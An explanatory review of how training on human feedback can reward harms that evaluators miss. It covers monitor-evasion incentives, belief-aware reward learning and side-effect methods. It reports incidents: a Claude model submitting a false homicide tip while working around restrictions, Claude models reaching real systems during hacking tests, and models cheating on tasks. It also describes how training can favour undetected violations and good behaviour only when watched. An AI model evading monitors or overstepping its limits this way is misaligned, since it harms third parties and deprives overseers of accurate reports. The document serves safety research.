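Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses incentives to explain why training might produce such results, but reports no experiment. In the analysis, an agent earns a reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects that it has broken a safety rule. Training can favour breaking the rule whenever this brings a higher expected reward after penalties.

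For example, suppose that success is worth 10, and that an agent succeeds half the time if it follows the rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it. Its expected reward is 5 for following the rule and 9 for breaking it, before any penalty. If the penalty is 20 and the monitor catches a violation with probability d, breaking the rule pays when

9 − 20d > 5

which means when d is below 0.2. Now suppose that the agent can break the rule in two ways. The monitor catches the first half the time, so its expected reward is 9 − 10 = −1. It catches the second only a tenth of the time, so its expected reward is 9 − 2 = 7. Training would remove the first kind of violation and encourage the second. If the agent used to break the rule in the first way on every task, detections would fall from 50% of tasks to 10%, although it would break the rule just as often.

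A penalty above 40 would make the second kind unprofitable too, but no penalty can discourage a violation that the monitor never catches. The vapour from solvent B is an example, because d is zero for a supervisor who cannot detect it.

Baum argues that a similar incentive can favour motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to a convenient conclusion, even if the reward never evaluates the reasoning directly. If so, leaving the reasoning out of the reward is not enough to keep it honest. Separate training in good behaviour may not be enough either, because an agent that can distinguish this training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during the training. A better monitor would help, but Baum expects further training to make agents better at evading it.

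How much these incentives matter in practice depends on how a company trains its models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that says the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is some evidence that more capable models don't inevitably cheat more, but how reassuring it is depends on how the testers detected cheating. In Google's training run, a test based on the model's own words would have shown a large improvement while other signs of cheating increased.

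### A false tip to the police

Incidents outside controlled experiments are harder to interpret. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case listed on the site. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* explains that the police had launched the site to collect tips about open homicide cases.

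Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the submission. The police, who had been unaware of it until then, found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

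Fortune does not report whether the model took the site for a working police service or a harmless practice page, what the model's overseers could see during the run, or why the discovery took so long. Anthropic says it gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the systems of the organisations involved.

The incident seems to belong with the harms visible only to the agent. The model could see the form and the false statement it was entering, and the police did not know that the statement came from an AI system. This classification is tentative, because Anthropic's staff might have been able to see the submission at the time, even if nobody looked. Anyone who opened the website's records could also have seen the tip, though they would have had to recognise it as false.

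The incident also does not show that the model exploited a blind spot. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. A model could submit a form for that reason without considering whether anyone was watching. There is no comparison with a model trained differently. The incident is therefore better evidence that an agent's action can go unnoticed for months than that training on human approval caused the action.

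If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent days on it. Neither the model nor Anthropic would have observed that harm, because the model's task would have been over by then and Anthropic would have had no view of the investigation.

### Harms that neither side could see

There is very little direct evidence about harms hidden from both the agent and its overseers. The studies above depended on researchers having information that the evaluators lacked. Wen and colleagues had the correct answers, and Google could examine the solutions as well as the reasoning. To measure a harm that neither the agent nor its overseers can see, researchers also need a separate source of information, and outside a simulation they have to know what to look for.

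Four security incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) come closer to this case. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. At first, neither the models nor the people running the tests knew that the targets could be real. The example is imperfect because the models encountered web addresses and other signs from which they might have inferred that the targets were real.

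Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, and found three of the incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

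This search was possible because internet connections leave recognisable traces, such as public IP addresses. The cleaning robot's records would contain no trace of the vapour from solvent B, so somebody would have to measure the air or study the staff's health.

Discovering the harm would still not show that training had made it more common. To show that, researchers would have to compare the trained agent with one trained differently, using measurements of the harm that neither the agents nor the evaluators had during training. In a simulation, researchers can write a hidden score that measures the harm. In a real building, they would need to record the air quality before anybody suspected the solvent, or repeat the cleaning with both agents after somebody suspected it.

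## If the evaluators' blind spots were known, could training correct for them?

Ordinary RLHF treats an evaluator's feedback as a judgment of what the agent did, but she is judging what she believes it did. A learning algorithm given her beliefs could instead attribute her feedback to the behaviour she believed had occurred. Lang and Forré give the example of OpenAI's simulated robot hand, which only appeared to hold a ball. Given the evaluator's belief that the hand had grasped the ball, the algorithm can treat her approval as evidence that she values grasping and reward real grasps from then on.

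Lang and colleagues worked out how much a learner could discover about an evaluator's values in this way. In some settings it could recover everything that matters for choosing a policy, but in others no amount of feedback would be enough.

### From rewards to apparent returns

Their theory breaks the evaluator's judgment into two calculations. The first, a map called Γ, computes each episode's return by adding up the discounted rewards of its states. Rewards cannot produce every possible return function. Without discounting, for instance, two episodes that pass through the same states in a different order must have the same return. The image of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of return functions that some choice of rewards can produce.

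The belief matrix B has a row for each observation the evaluator might make, such as a particular log file, and a column for each possible episode. Each entry is the probability she gives to that episode after that observation. Multiplying B by the list of true returns gives the apparent return of each observation. The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that do not affect any apparent return.

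Theorem 5.2 applies to a learner that knows B and has unlimited comparisons. A return function G̃ fits all of the evaluator's choices exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here G is the true return function, c is a constant, and Lang and colleagues call the intersection ker B ∩ im Γ the ambiguity. The proof uses the fact that each choice frequency corresponds to exactly one difference in apparent return. Two return functions that predict the same choices must therefore have the same apparent returns, up to a constant. Apart from that constant, B maps the difference between the two functions to zero, so the difference is in ker B. Since rewards produced both functions, rewards can also produce their difference, so it is also in im Γ.

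Adding the constant doesn't change which policy is best, but adding G′ can. If the evaluator sees everything and knows it, ker B contains only zero, so the ambiguity disappears.

### How different values can produce the same feedback

Suppose a robot leaves a room with a clean floor and either clean air, for a return of 5, or vapour, for a return of −5. The two states look the same to the supervisor, who gives vapour a probability of 20%. The table compares her true values with another set that would produce the same feedback.

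| | Clean air | Vapour | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5 | −5 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3 |
| Alternative values | 0 | 15 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 15 = 3 |

With β = 1, she would prefer a visibly streaky floor worth 4 about 73% of the time under either set of values. The learner cannot distinguish the two sets from her choices, even with an exact model of her beliefs. If it adopted the alternative values, it would train the robot to fill the room with vapour.

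The problem here is that the two states always look the same. An unreliable view can be less of an obstacle. In an example from Lang and colleagues, two outcomes are worth 2 and −1, and the evaluator's view indicates the right one two thirds of the time. If she considers them equally likely beforehand, a view that suggests the better outcome has an apparent return of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1, and a view that suggests the worse one has an apparent return of 0. A learner that knows the error rate can work out that the true difference between the outcomes is 3, even without knowing which view she had on each occasion. This works only if the pattern of views for each outcome is not a blend of the patterns for other outcomes.

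Timing can also help reveal the values of hidden actions. Suppose a robot leaves the camera's view either to empty its tank properly, worth 5 per step, or to pour the contents into a storm drain, worth −5 per step. After an absence of one step, the supervisor thinks it 80% likely that the robot used the drain. After two steps, she thinks it 50% likely. Compared with staying in view, the short absence has an apparent return of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−5) = −3, and the long one has an apparent return of 0. Many pairs of values fit either return alone, but only 5 and −5 fit both. Lang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an evaluator who knows the agent's policy and reasons correctly.

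### Why one software example is ambiguous and the other is not

In Example A, where the agent may hide a failed CUDA installation, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The feedback therefore reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If she considers them equally likely, a learner would predict the same choices from her if it gave both a value of 10 or if it gave 0 to a success with normal logging and 20 to a success with error messages off. A learner that settled on 0 and 20 would teach the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs. Stopping after installing the drivers and hiding a failure also leave identical logs, so the learner can raise one return and lower the other without changing the choices it predicts.

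Example B also contains two episodes with identical logs, since quietly installing NumPy looks the same as skipping it. But here the learner can work out the value of skipping from other episodes:

1. It compares a visibly failed NumPy installation, attempted without Python, with doing nothing. This gives the cost of a failure.
2. It looks at episodes in which Python installs and NumPy then visibly fails. Removing the cost of the failure leaves the value of installing Python and stopping, which is the same as skipping NumPy.
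3. It returns to the log that could mean either. At a trust of 0.9, this log's apparent value is 4.5 above the value of skipping, so a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 more than skipping.

The ambiguity is zero because any change in rewards that alters the returns of these two episodes also alters the feedback on episodes that the evaluator sees clearly. The calculation requires her to give the quiet installation some probability, because at a trust of 0 the last step would divide by zero.

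### Training with the correct beliefs

Lang and colleagues tested this correction in both examples, again with a simulated evaluator. The belief-aware learner used B to calculate apparent returns from its fitted rewards, and adjusted the rewards until they predicted the evaluator's choices for all 28 pairs of episodes. The penalty r was 1 throughout.

| Setting | Ordinary training | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
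|---|---|---|---|
| A: success rate 0.5, suspicion 0.5 | Attempt, hide errors | Attempt, hide errors | Attempt, log errors |
| A: success rate 0.1, suspicion 0.9 | Attempt, log errors | Stop | Stop |
| B: success rate 0.5, trust 0.9 | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| B: success rate 0.5, trust 0.1 | Install with verbose log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four settings, and ordinary training found it in none. The theory explains both successes in Example B. In Example A, ambiguity remains in both settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success to luck. All ten training runs produced the same policy, so the luck was probably in which compatible reward function this fitting method tends to reach, rather than in a single run.

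The evaluator's ratings would not reflect the improvement. At a trust of 0.1, belief-aware training led to quiet installation, even though she would have rated it below verbose installation. A developer using this method would have to rely on the model of her beliefs rather than her opinion of the result.

That trust could be misplaced, because belief-aware training can do worse than ordinary training. In another example from the paper, options a and b look alike and are equally good, while c is visibly better. Say that a and b are worth 1 each and c is worth 2. Ordinary training correctly selects c, because the apparent returns equal the true ones. But if the evaluator thinks that a and b are equally likely, values of 6 for a and −4 for b also fit her choices, since they too average 1. A belief-aware learner that settled on those values would select a. Lang and colleagues leave open how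 a learner should choose among return functions that fit the evaluator's choices, or act cautiously when it cannot.

### How accurate the model of her beliefs must be

A developer would know B only approximately. Theorem 5.4 covers small errors in B when there is no ambiguity. If the size of the error is at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the learner's return function G̃ satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

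where ‖ ‖ measures overall size. The factor Q is large when quite different return functions would lead to nearly the same apparent returns. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's score, which limits how much true return the learner can lose by choosing the wrong policy.

Example B shows why Q matters. Suppose the evaluator's trust is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.8. The learner infers that a quiet success is worth 4.5/0.8 ≈ 5.6 instead of 5, and still installs NumPy quietly. Now suppose her trust is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.2. The apparent value of the short log is 0.5, so the learner infers that a quiet success is worth 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A success with a verbose log is worth 4, so the learner wrongly goes back to verbose logging. The same error of 0.1 changes the policy only in the second case, because an evaluator who hardly ever believes in quiet installations provides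 little information about their value.

An ideal evaluator, who knows the agent's policy and the environment and reasons perfectly, would not need the correction because her ratings are already accurate on average. She could calculate the policy's average return without observing anything. Observations would change her view of individual episodes, but these changes would cancel out over many episodes. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. In the cleaning robot example, the supervisor would already have to know that solvent B gives off a harmful vapour, and then she could forbid it.

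### Replacing whole histories with features

Writing down B for a real task would require listing every possible history. Lang and Forré propose a more manageable alternative in which the evaluator has beliefs about features. For simplicity, they assume she gives each observation a numerical score. The method requires knowing which features matter to her, how strongly each is present in an episode, and how strongly she believed it was present. The learner uses her scores and beliefs to solve for the value of each feature, then applies those values to the features actually present.

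A belief model is called complete if this procedure leaves no ambiguity about the true return. It is complete whenever the real features of every possible episode can be written as a weighted sum of the sets of features the evaluator believed she saw, even if she was wrong about some episodes.

In one of their examples, an evaluator scores computer code. She cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. She sees four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Since she believes none of them has a vulnerability, her scores don't show how much she dislikes vulnerabilities. The learner might even conclude that she likes them.

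Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that she notices. Suppose she scores this code at −3 and otherwise identical code, in which she sees no vulnerability, at 2. The learner can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 and correct her score for the code whose vulnerability she missed from 2 to −3. A single detected case is enough, provided the learner can recognise the vulnerabilities she overlooks.

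Prior knowledge of the evaluator's values can also remove ambiguity. In another example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and earns a reward for pressing a button, but the evaluator watches from below and cannot tell the upper row from the lower one. Without other information, a learner could reward a press in one arrangement and penalise it in the mirror image, because the two effects cancel out in everything she sees. If the learner starts from the assumption that she does not care about the grid's orientation, it must give both arrangements the same reward, which removes the ambiguity.

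### Using an AI model to represent the evaluator's beliefs

Nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore look for a belief model that covers the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of returns and scores that the true model allows. A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true model. If the covering model is complete, the learner can use it to recover the correct return function without knowing the evaluator's actual features.

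They propose building such a model from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. The network would process what the evaluator saw, and the learner would fit a linear formula that predicts her scores from the network's activations. The learner would then estimate the true return by applying the same formula to a network's activations on the complete episode. This approach relies on evidence that many human concepts can be extracted from networks' activations with a linear formula.

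The activations used to predict her scores have to reflect her beliefs, including her mistakes. If she lacked information, the developer could give the network only what she saw. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model's training inputs no longer include anything hidden from her. If she saw everything but misunderstood it, the developer could instruct the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version.

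Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. Telling a network to think like a person may change what it writes without changing what it represents internally. They cite research in which activations sometimes revealed whether a statement was true even when the network's output was false. If the same happened here, the activations would represent a vulnerability that the evaluator had missed, and the learner would treat her approval as approval of the vulnerability. Lang and Forré report no experiments, but suggest testing the method on simulated evaluators with known beliefs.

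### Who supplies the belief model?

The developer cannot infer both the evaluator's beliefs and her values from her ratings alone. In Example B, an apparent value of 4.5 could mean that she thinks there is a 90% chance of an installation worth 5, or a 45% chance of one worth 10. The developer needs separate evidence about her beliefs, such as her answer when asked what she thinks happened. But she may not be able to describe her beliefs accurately, and different evaluators may interpret the same log differently.

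What people hear about the agent can also change their beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities had a statistically significant effect on their preferences. Its theory concerns beliefs about what the agent will be able to do after training. A person may prefer a shorter path because they assume the trained agent will follow it perfectly, when a longer one would be safer for an agent that makes mistakes. The matrix B describes only beliefs about what has already happened, so it would not capture this assumption.

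An evaluator may also become more suspicious as she learns how the agent behaves, so a fixed model of her beliefs would become outdated. Li and colleagues argue that methods for assessing fixed models offer limited insight into how deception adapts to repeated feedback. They instead treat the problem as a game between an agent and a monitor with a partial view.

### When the evaluator has no belief about the harm

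If the cleaning robot's supervisor has never considered vapour, she gives it a probability of zero whatever she observes. Her feedback is then the same whether the vapour's value is −10, 0 or 1,000. A learner that assumes a value of 0 prefers solvent B, as it would after ordinary training, and one that settles on a large positive value will seek the vapour out. Lang and Forré's sufficient condition for completeness therefore requires that, for each harmful feature that can occur, the evaluator sometimes believes it is present.

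A belief model can at least help a developer find some of these gaps. The ambiguity depends on the evaluator's beliefs, not her true values, so the developer can calculate it before collecting any feedback. If the calculation shows that her feedback will contain no information about vapour, the developer can show her a room where a gas detector displays a high reading. But the calculation can reveal this gap only if the developer's list of features already includes vapour or a proxy for it.

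The learner must also be able to tell when the vapour is present. Both theories let the learned return function use the complete episode, which Lang and Forré acknowledge may be unrealistic in complex environments. They suggest extending the theory to learners that also see only part of the episode. A robot with such a partial view could learn that vapour is worth −10 and still choose solvent B, because nothing in its description of the room connects the solvent with vapour.

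## What happens when the agent's own model leaves out what it damages?

When a robot dirties a rug in front of its owner, the owner can object, but whether the objection helps depends on how the robot represents its situation. A planning agent uses an internal model to predict the results of its actions, and that model usually covers only what matters for the task. If the model leaves out rugs, the robot predicts the same result whether or not a rug is in its path. According to the position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), the risk of side effects may grow as agents come to plan with models learned from data.

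### Observing the damage or only its cause

A robot that never observes the dirt can still learn from its owner's penalties if it records the type of surface under its box. It must then decide how much worse to do its task to avoid a penalty. Task performance and penalties are awkward to add together if one is measured in seconds and the other is the cost of cleaning a rug. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) gives the agent a slack, the largest loss on the task that the user will accept. The agent first works out how well it could do the task if it ignored side effects. It then looks for the plan with the lowest penalty among those that fall short of this by no more than the slack. If the direct route takes 20 seconds and a clean one takes 24, a slack of 4 seconds lets the robot go around the rug.

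The agent can also calculate the slack it needs by planning again without any action known to cause the side effect, then comparing the expected costs of the two plans. In simulations by Saisubramanian and colleagues, this slack was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task. If rugs cover the whole floor, no permitted plan remains, and the user has to choose a slack and accept some damage.

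Other methods need the agent to observe the damage itself. The table groups the ten methods compared in the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues. Two of the methods are variants of others. The last column adds what each method requires of the agent's state.

| Method | Must the agent observe the side effect? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave features unchanged unless a person allows the change | Yes | The affected features |
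| Limit departures from a baseline state | Yes | The affected features |
| Infer people's preferences from how they have arranged the environment | Yes | The affected features |
| Preserve the ability to perform future tasks | Yes | The affected features |
| Infer the intended reward from the one the designer wrote | No | None listed |
| Preserve the ability to pursue other goals | No | Enough detail to calculate that ability |
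| Learn a penalty from feedback, within a slack | No | The conditions that trigger the harm |
| Have a person change the environment | No | None |

A method that penalizes departures from a baseline can miss damage to things the agent's model leaves out. Suppose a robot dirties a rug that its state representation omits. The room has the same description before and after, so the calculated departure is zero and the robot receives no penalty.

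### When a rug and a bare floor look the same

Suppose a robot pushes boxes across many rooms. Its state includes its position and whether it is pushing a box, but not what is on the floor. In 30% of the rooms, the direct route crosses a rug, and dirtying the rug carries a penalty of 10 points, which is the harm to the owner. A detour along the wall always avoids the rug but carries a penalty of 4 points for the extra time. The owner sees every rug and reports the exact penalty for dirtying it.

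The robot receives a penalty of 10 for 30% of its direct crossings and 0 for the rest. Nothing in its state separates the two groups, so a model that minimises its squared error predicts the average for both:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

Since 3 is less than 4, the robot takes the direct route in every room and dirties every rug. A robot that could recognise rugs would make the detour only in rooms with a rug, for an average loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The owner therefore loses an extra 1.8 per room on average because of the missing feature. More feedback would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 3 more precise.

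This kind of aliasing can also make an agent too cautious. If half the rooms had rugs, the learned penalty would be 5 and the robot would make the detour everywhere, losing an average of 4 per room instead of the 2 it would lose by detouring only around rugs. A slack would not solve the problem either, because the robot would cross every rug with a slack below 4 and would also go around bare floors with a slack of 4 or more.

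Saisubramanian and colleagues write that their approach extends naturally to cases where one state in the agent's model stands for several real ones, by using the expected penalty. In the rug example, the expected penalty is 3, so the robot crosses every rug. They also tested agents whose states lacked the relevant features. In a box-pushing simulation, they removed the type of surface, so the agent could learn only from whether it was pushing a box. In a driving simulation, they removed puddles and nearby pedestrians, leaving only the car's speed. The agent became worse at avoiding side effects in both. If the driving agent's model includes only speed, it can't slow down just for puddles. It can still splash fewer people by driving slowly everywhere, but that doubles the cost of each move in this simulation.

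### Penalties that depend on the past

A penalty is Markovian if the agent's current state and action are enough to predict it, and non-Markovian if predicting it also requires information about the past. The name comes from Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The same penalty can be Markovian for one agent and non-Markovian for another. Suppose only bedrooms have rugs. A robot whose state includes the room type can predict the penalty from its current state. A robot whose state leaves out the room type might still predict it by remembering which door it came through. But if nothing in the robot's history differs between rooms with rugs and rooms without them, memory won't help it predict the penalty.

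Some penalties are non-Markovian because the harm depends on how often something happens. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles. Its user may tolerate an occasional splash but not frequent ones, and the car's state doesn't include the number of splashes so far. Dividing the penalty among the splashes does not work. If two splashes are acceptable and a third brings a penalty of 10, assigning 3.3 to each would penalise a single harmless splash and bring the total for six splashes to about 20.

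Engineers could add a counter to the state, but each addition multiplies the number of states the agent has to plan for. Srivastava and colleagues instead gave the agent a finite-state controller, a small memory with a fixed number of settings, called nodes. After each step, the controller moves to another node depending on a few facts about that step, such as whether the car was going fast and whether there was a puddle. At the end of the episode, it predicts no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. The agent learns the controller from past episodes labeled this way. It then plans over combinations of a node and a state, limiting how often each side effect occurs and how much task performance it gives up. With eight nodes, there are up to eight times as many combinations as states, far fewer than a complete record of the past would require.

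In a box-pushing simulation, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counted as a mild side effect and dirtying more counted as severe. After training on 75 episodes, a controller with four nodes classified 67% of the test episodes correctly, and one with eight nodes classified 91.4%. An agent that ignored side effects caused severe damage in 95% of runs. With the eight-node controller and a slack of 20%, the agent caused no severe damage, but with a slack of 15% the planner found no solution. The earlier slack method caused mild or severe damage in about 97% of runs at every slack tested, even with a perfect model of the immediate side effects.

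The earlier method did badly partly because of how it divides the slack. It allows each decision a loss of only (1 − γ) times the total, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 5, that is 0.05 per decision. In one small test, the robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, at an extra loss of 5. This was within the total slack but above the allowance for a single decision, so the robot never wrapped the box. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of dividing the slack better as well as the benefit of memory.

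Memory also helps only if the controller receives the relevant information. The robot in these simulations could see the type of surface, and the researchers supplied the rule that turned each step into facts for the controller. The controller kept track of how much of the rug the robot had dirtied, but it could not have discovered a rug that the robot couldn't see. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) also learn such temporal patterns, and extend the approach to continuous environments, in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*.

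### Finding out where to ask for help

An agent that can't distinguish a rug from a bare floor can still learn that crossing a room sometimes causes damage. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that learn in a simulator and then act in a world with features the simulator lacks. In its example, a car trained without ambulances keeps driving when it should pull over for one. The paper defines a blind spot as a state in the agent's model that covers at least one real situation where the agent's chosen action is unacceptable.

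Under this definition, one objection to the agent's action is enough to mark the state as a blind spot, so the agent doesn't average the feedback. No number of approvals proves the state safe. If 30% of rooms have rugs, ten approvals in a row would occur by chance less than 3% of the time, but if only 1% have rugs, a hundred in a row would occur 37% of the time.

Once the agent has marked a state, it can ask a person what to do there. In the rug example, the owner would tell the robot when to make a detour, which would reduce the average cost from 3 to 1.2. Asking is therefore worthwhile if each question costs the owner less than 1.8.

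The agent also has to predict blind spots in states where nobody has given feedback. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use statistics to combine the conflicting labels for each state, then train a classifier on the results. They assume that blind spots correlate with something the agent does represent. A car that can't recognise an ambulance may still detect an unusually large vehicle, and a robot that can't see rugs may learn to ask for help mainly in large rooms.

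They tested the method in two simple games with a simulated expert who could see everything. In one, a version of *Flappy Bird*, the agent steers a bird between pipes. Flying high is safe near steel pipes but brings a penalty of 100 near certain copper ones, and the agent can't tell the metals apart. The table gives the results for a lenient expert, who objected only to the worse mistakes.

| How the agent learned when to ask | Reward | Share of decisions on which it asked |
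|---|---|---|
| It never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with a review of each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations alone | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections while the agent acted | −125 | 14% |
| It always asked | 13 | 100% |

Corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, with only 14% of the questions. Reviewed demonstrations did worse than no help. The expert flew low near copper pipes from the start, so the demonstrations did not include the dangerous positions an untrained agent would reach. In the review, the expert also accepted the agent's first moves upward because they were not yet dangerous. The agent then flew high without asking. When the expert accepted only the best action, reviewed demonstrations scored −151, about as well as corrections.

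The classifier identified blind spots much better from feedback on randomly chosen states. In the other game, where the agent catches falling fruit, it scored at least 0.99 out of 1 with a strict expert and random states, but below 0.5 with demonstrations or corrections. But as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, people don't normally give feedback on random moments.

### Learning which feature is missing

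Asking for help leaves the agent's description of the world unchanged. In some cases the agent already receives the missing information but has learned to ignore it. A robot trained in a simulator with bare floors has no reason to use the colour of the floor, even if its camera records it. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, use human demonstrations to work out which ignored features matter:

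1. The agent fits a model that predicts the person's actions from everything the agent can perceive, and keeps the features that contribute to the prediction.
2. It removes the features that add nothing to those it already uses. A camera's estimate of the distance to the next car is unnecessary if the agent has a proximity sensor.
3. It looks for situations where it would act differently from the person and one of the remaining features is present. It treats these as likely blind spots of its own.

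If people carry boxes around dark red patches of floor, for instance, the robot could learn that the colour matters without knowing what a rug is.

The people in this setting also have blind spots. On a simulated highway, the agent had never encountered an ambulance, and the human, played by another trained program, could not cope with trucks. The agent estimated how likely each of them was to have a blind spot and gave control to the one with the lower probability. This earned almost as much reward as the best possible rule for sharing control. The features had to be chosen carefully, because the trees were green in the simulator and red everywhere else. An agent that used every feature treated the red trees as a sign of danger and left all the driving to the human.

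An agent whose model omits a feature can recover it only by perceiving the feature or something correlated with it. If a noisy signal reveals 30% of ambulances, Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect the agent to hand over control for those and miss the others. They also exclude situations in which both the agent and the human have a blind spot. They assume in their calculation that at least one of the two can act safely, and their rule always gives control to one of them.

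An outside observer may also be able to diagnose a missing feature from the agent's behaviour. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) presents a model that infers from demonstrations which features an actor fails to observe and what it assumes in their place. If a robot takes the direct route across rugs and bare floors alike, the observer might infer that it doesn't detect rugs and assumes all floors are bare. Random mistakes can mislead the observer. In a simulated grid where the agent acted with 30% noise, a version of the model that ignored noise inferred extra blind spots. Accounting for noise made the estimates more accurate, though the noise level was harder to estimate than the blind spots.

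### Changing the room instead of the robot

The owner could also put a protective sheet over the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, developed a method for choosing such changes. The agent plans its task as usual and shows the person, called the designer, some examples of what it will do. The designer estimates the penalty for the resulting side effects. If it is too high, the designer selects the change with the greatest net benefit:

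benefit = penalty before the change − penalty after it − cost of the change

The agent then plans again in the altered environment to check whether the change has made its task too difficult. The process repeats until the penalty is acceptable or no remaining change is worth making. If a sheet costs 20 and each crossing of the rug does 10 worth of damage, then after two crossings the sheet has prevented as much damage as it cost.

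A robot whose state omits the rug will follow the same route after somebody covers the rug with a sheet. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove more generally that a change doesn't alter an agent's policy if it affects only features the policy doesn't depend on. Because the robot's state omits the rug, the robot can't learn about it, but the sheet also won't disrupt the robot's work.

In the box-pushing simulation, the designer could choose from 24 changes to the environment, including covering the rug and moving a vase. After seeing at most five examples of the robot's behaviour, the designer could pick a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's route. Testing only three sufficiently different changes worked about as well as testing all 24. Learning from feedback did not prevent the damage, partly because the robot's state representation omitted the rug and partly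 because the experiment did not allow the robot to take a longer route.

One change to the environment can also help many agents. In a driving simulation with 10 to 300 cars, filling potholes or lowering speed limits reduced the damage for all the cars, while the feedback method required someone to supervise each car.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein examined whether people would make such changes in two surveys with 180 valid responses each. For a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning, 74% of respondents were willing to put up a protective sheet, and 64% of those (about 48% of all respondents) would pay $10 for it. For a self-driving car that drives fast over potholes, 92.5% were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed, and 62% of those would pay $50 for it. Respondents were stating what they intended to do, and the harms were mild.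 The sensor also changes the car rather than the road, so the 92.5% figure is not good evidence that people would alter their surroundings.

The designer needs to know about the harm, but not how the agent represents the world. A supervisor who is unaware of the vapour from solvent B would put its penalty at zero both before and after installing a fan. She would then count only the fan's cost and leave the room as it is.

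## What can feedback teach about a harm that neither side observes?

A supervisor who has never considered vapour gives the same feedback whether or not it is harmful, so the robot cannot learn from her whether the vapour does harm. The table compares a world where the vapour causes a harm of 10 with one where it causes none.

| | Solvent A | Solvent B |
|---|---|---|
| True return if the vapour is harmful | 4 | −5 |
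| True return if the vapour is harmless | 4 | 5 |
| Apparent return in either world | 4 | 5 |

### Two worlds with the same feedback

In both worlds the supervisor sees the same floors and, as before, prefers solvent B about 73% of the time. The robot's sensor readings are also the same. Any learner therefore receives data with the same distribution in both worlds and, on average, uses solvent B equally often. The table shows how much it loses per cleaning compared with always using the better solvent.

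| Share of cleanings with solvent B | Loss if the vapour is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

Using solvent B one time in ten minimizes the worst-case loss across the two worlds. That loss is still 0.9 per cleaning, and more comparisons would not reduce it.

A learner could instead start with a probability h that the vapour is harmful. Solvent A is then better on average when 9h > 1 − h, that is, when h is above 0.1. But the feedback is equally likely whether or not the vapour is harmful, so it never changes h, and the learner's choice depends on the value of h it assumed before training.

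This argument is an inference from Lang and colleagues' model of human choice, though they do not make it themselves. It is a small instance of their ambiguity theorem, since the two worlds' return functions produce the same feedback. It holds only if the feedback, the sensor readings and the learner's starting assumptions are the same in both worlds.

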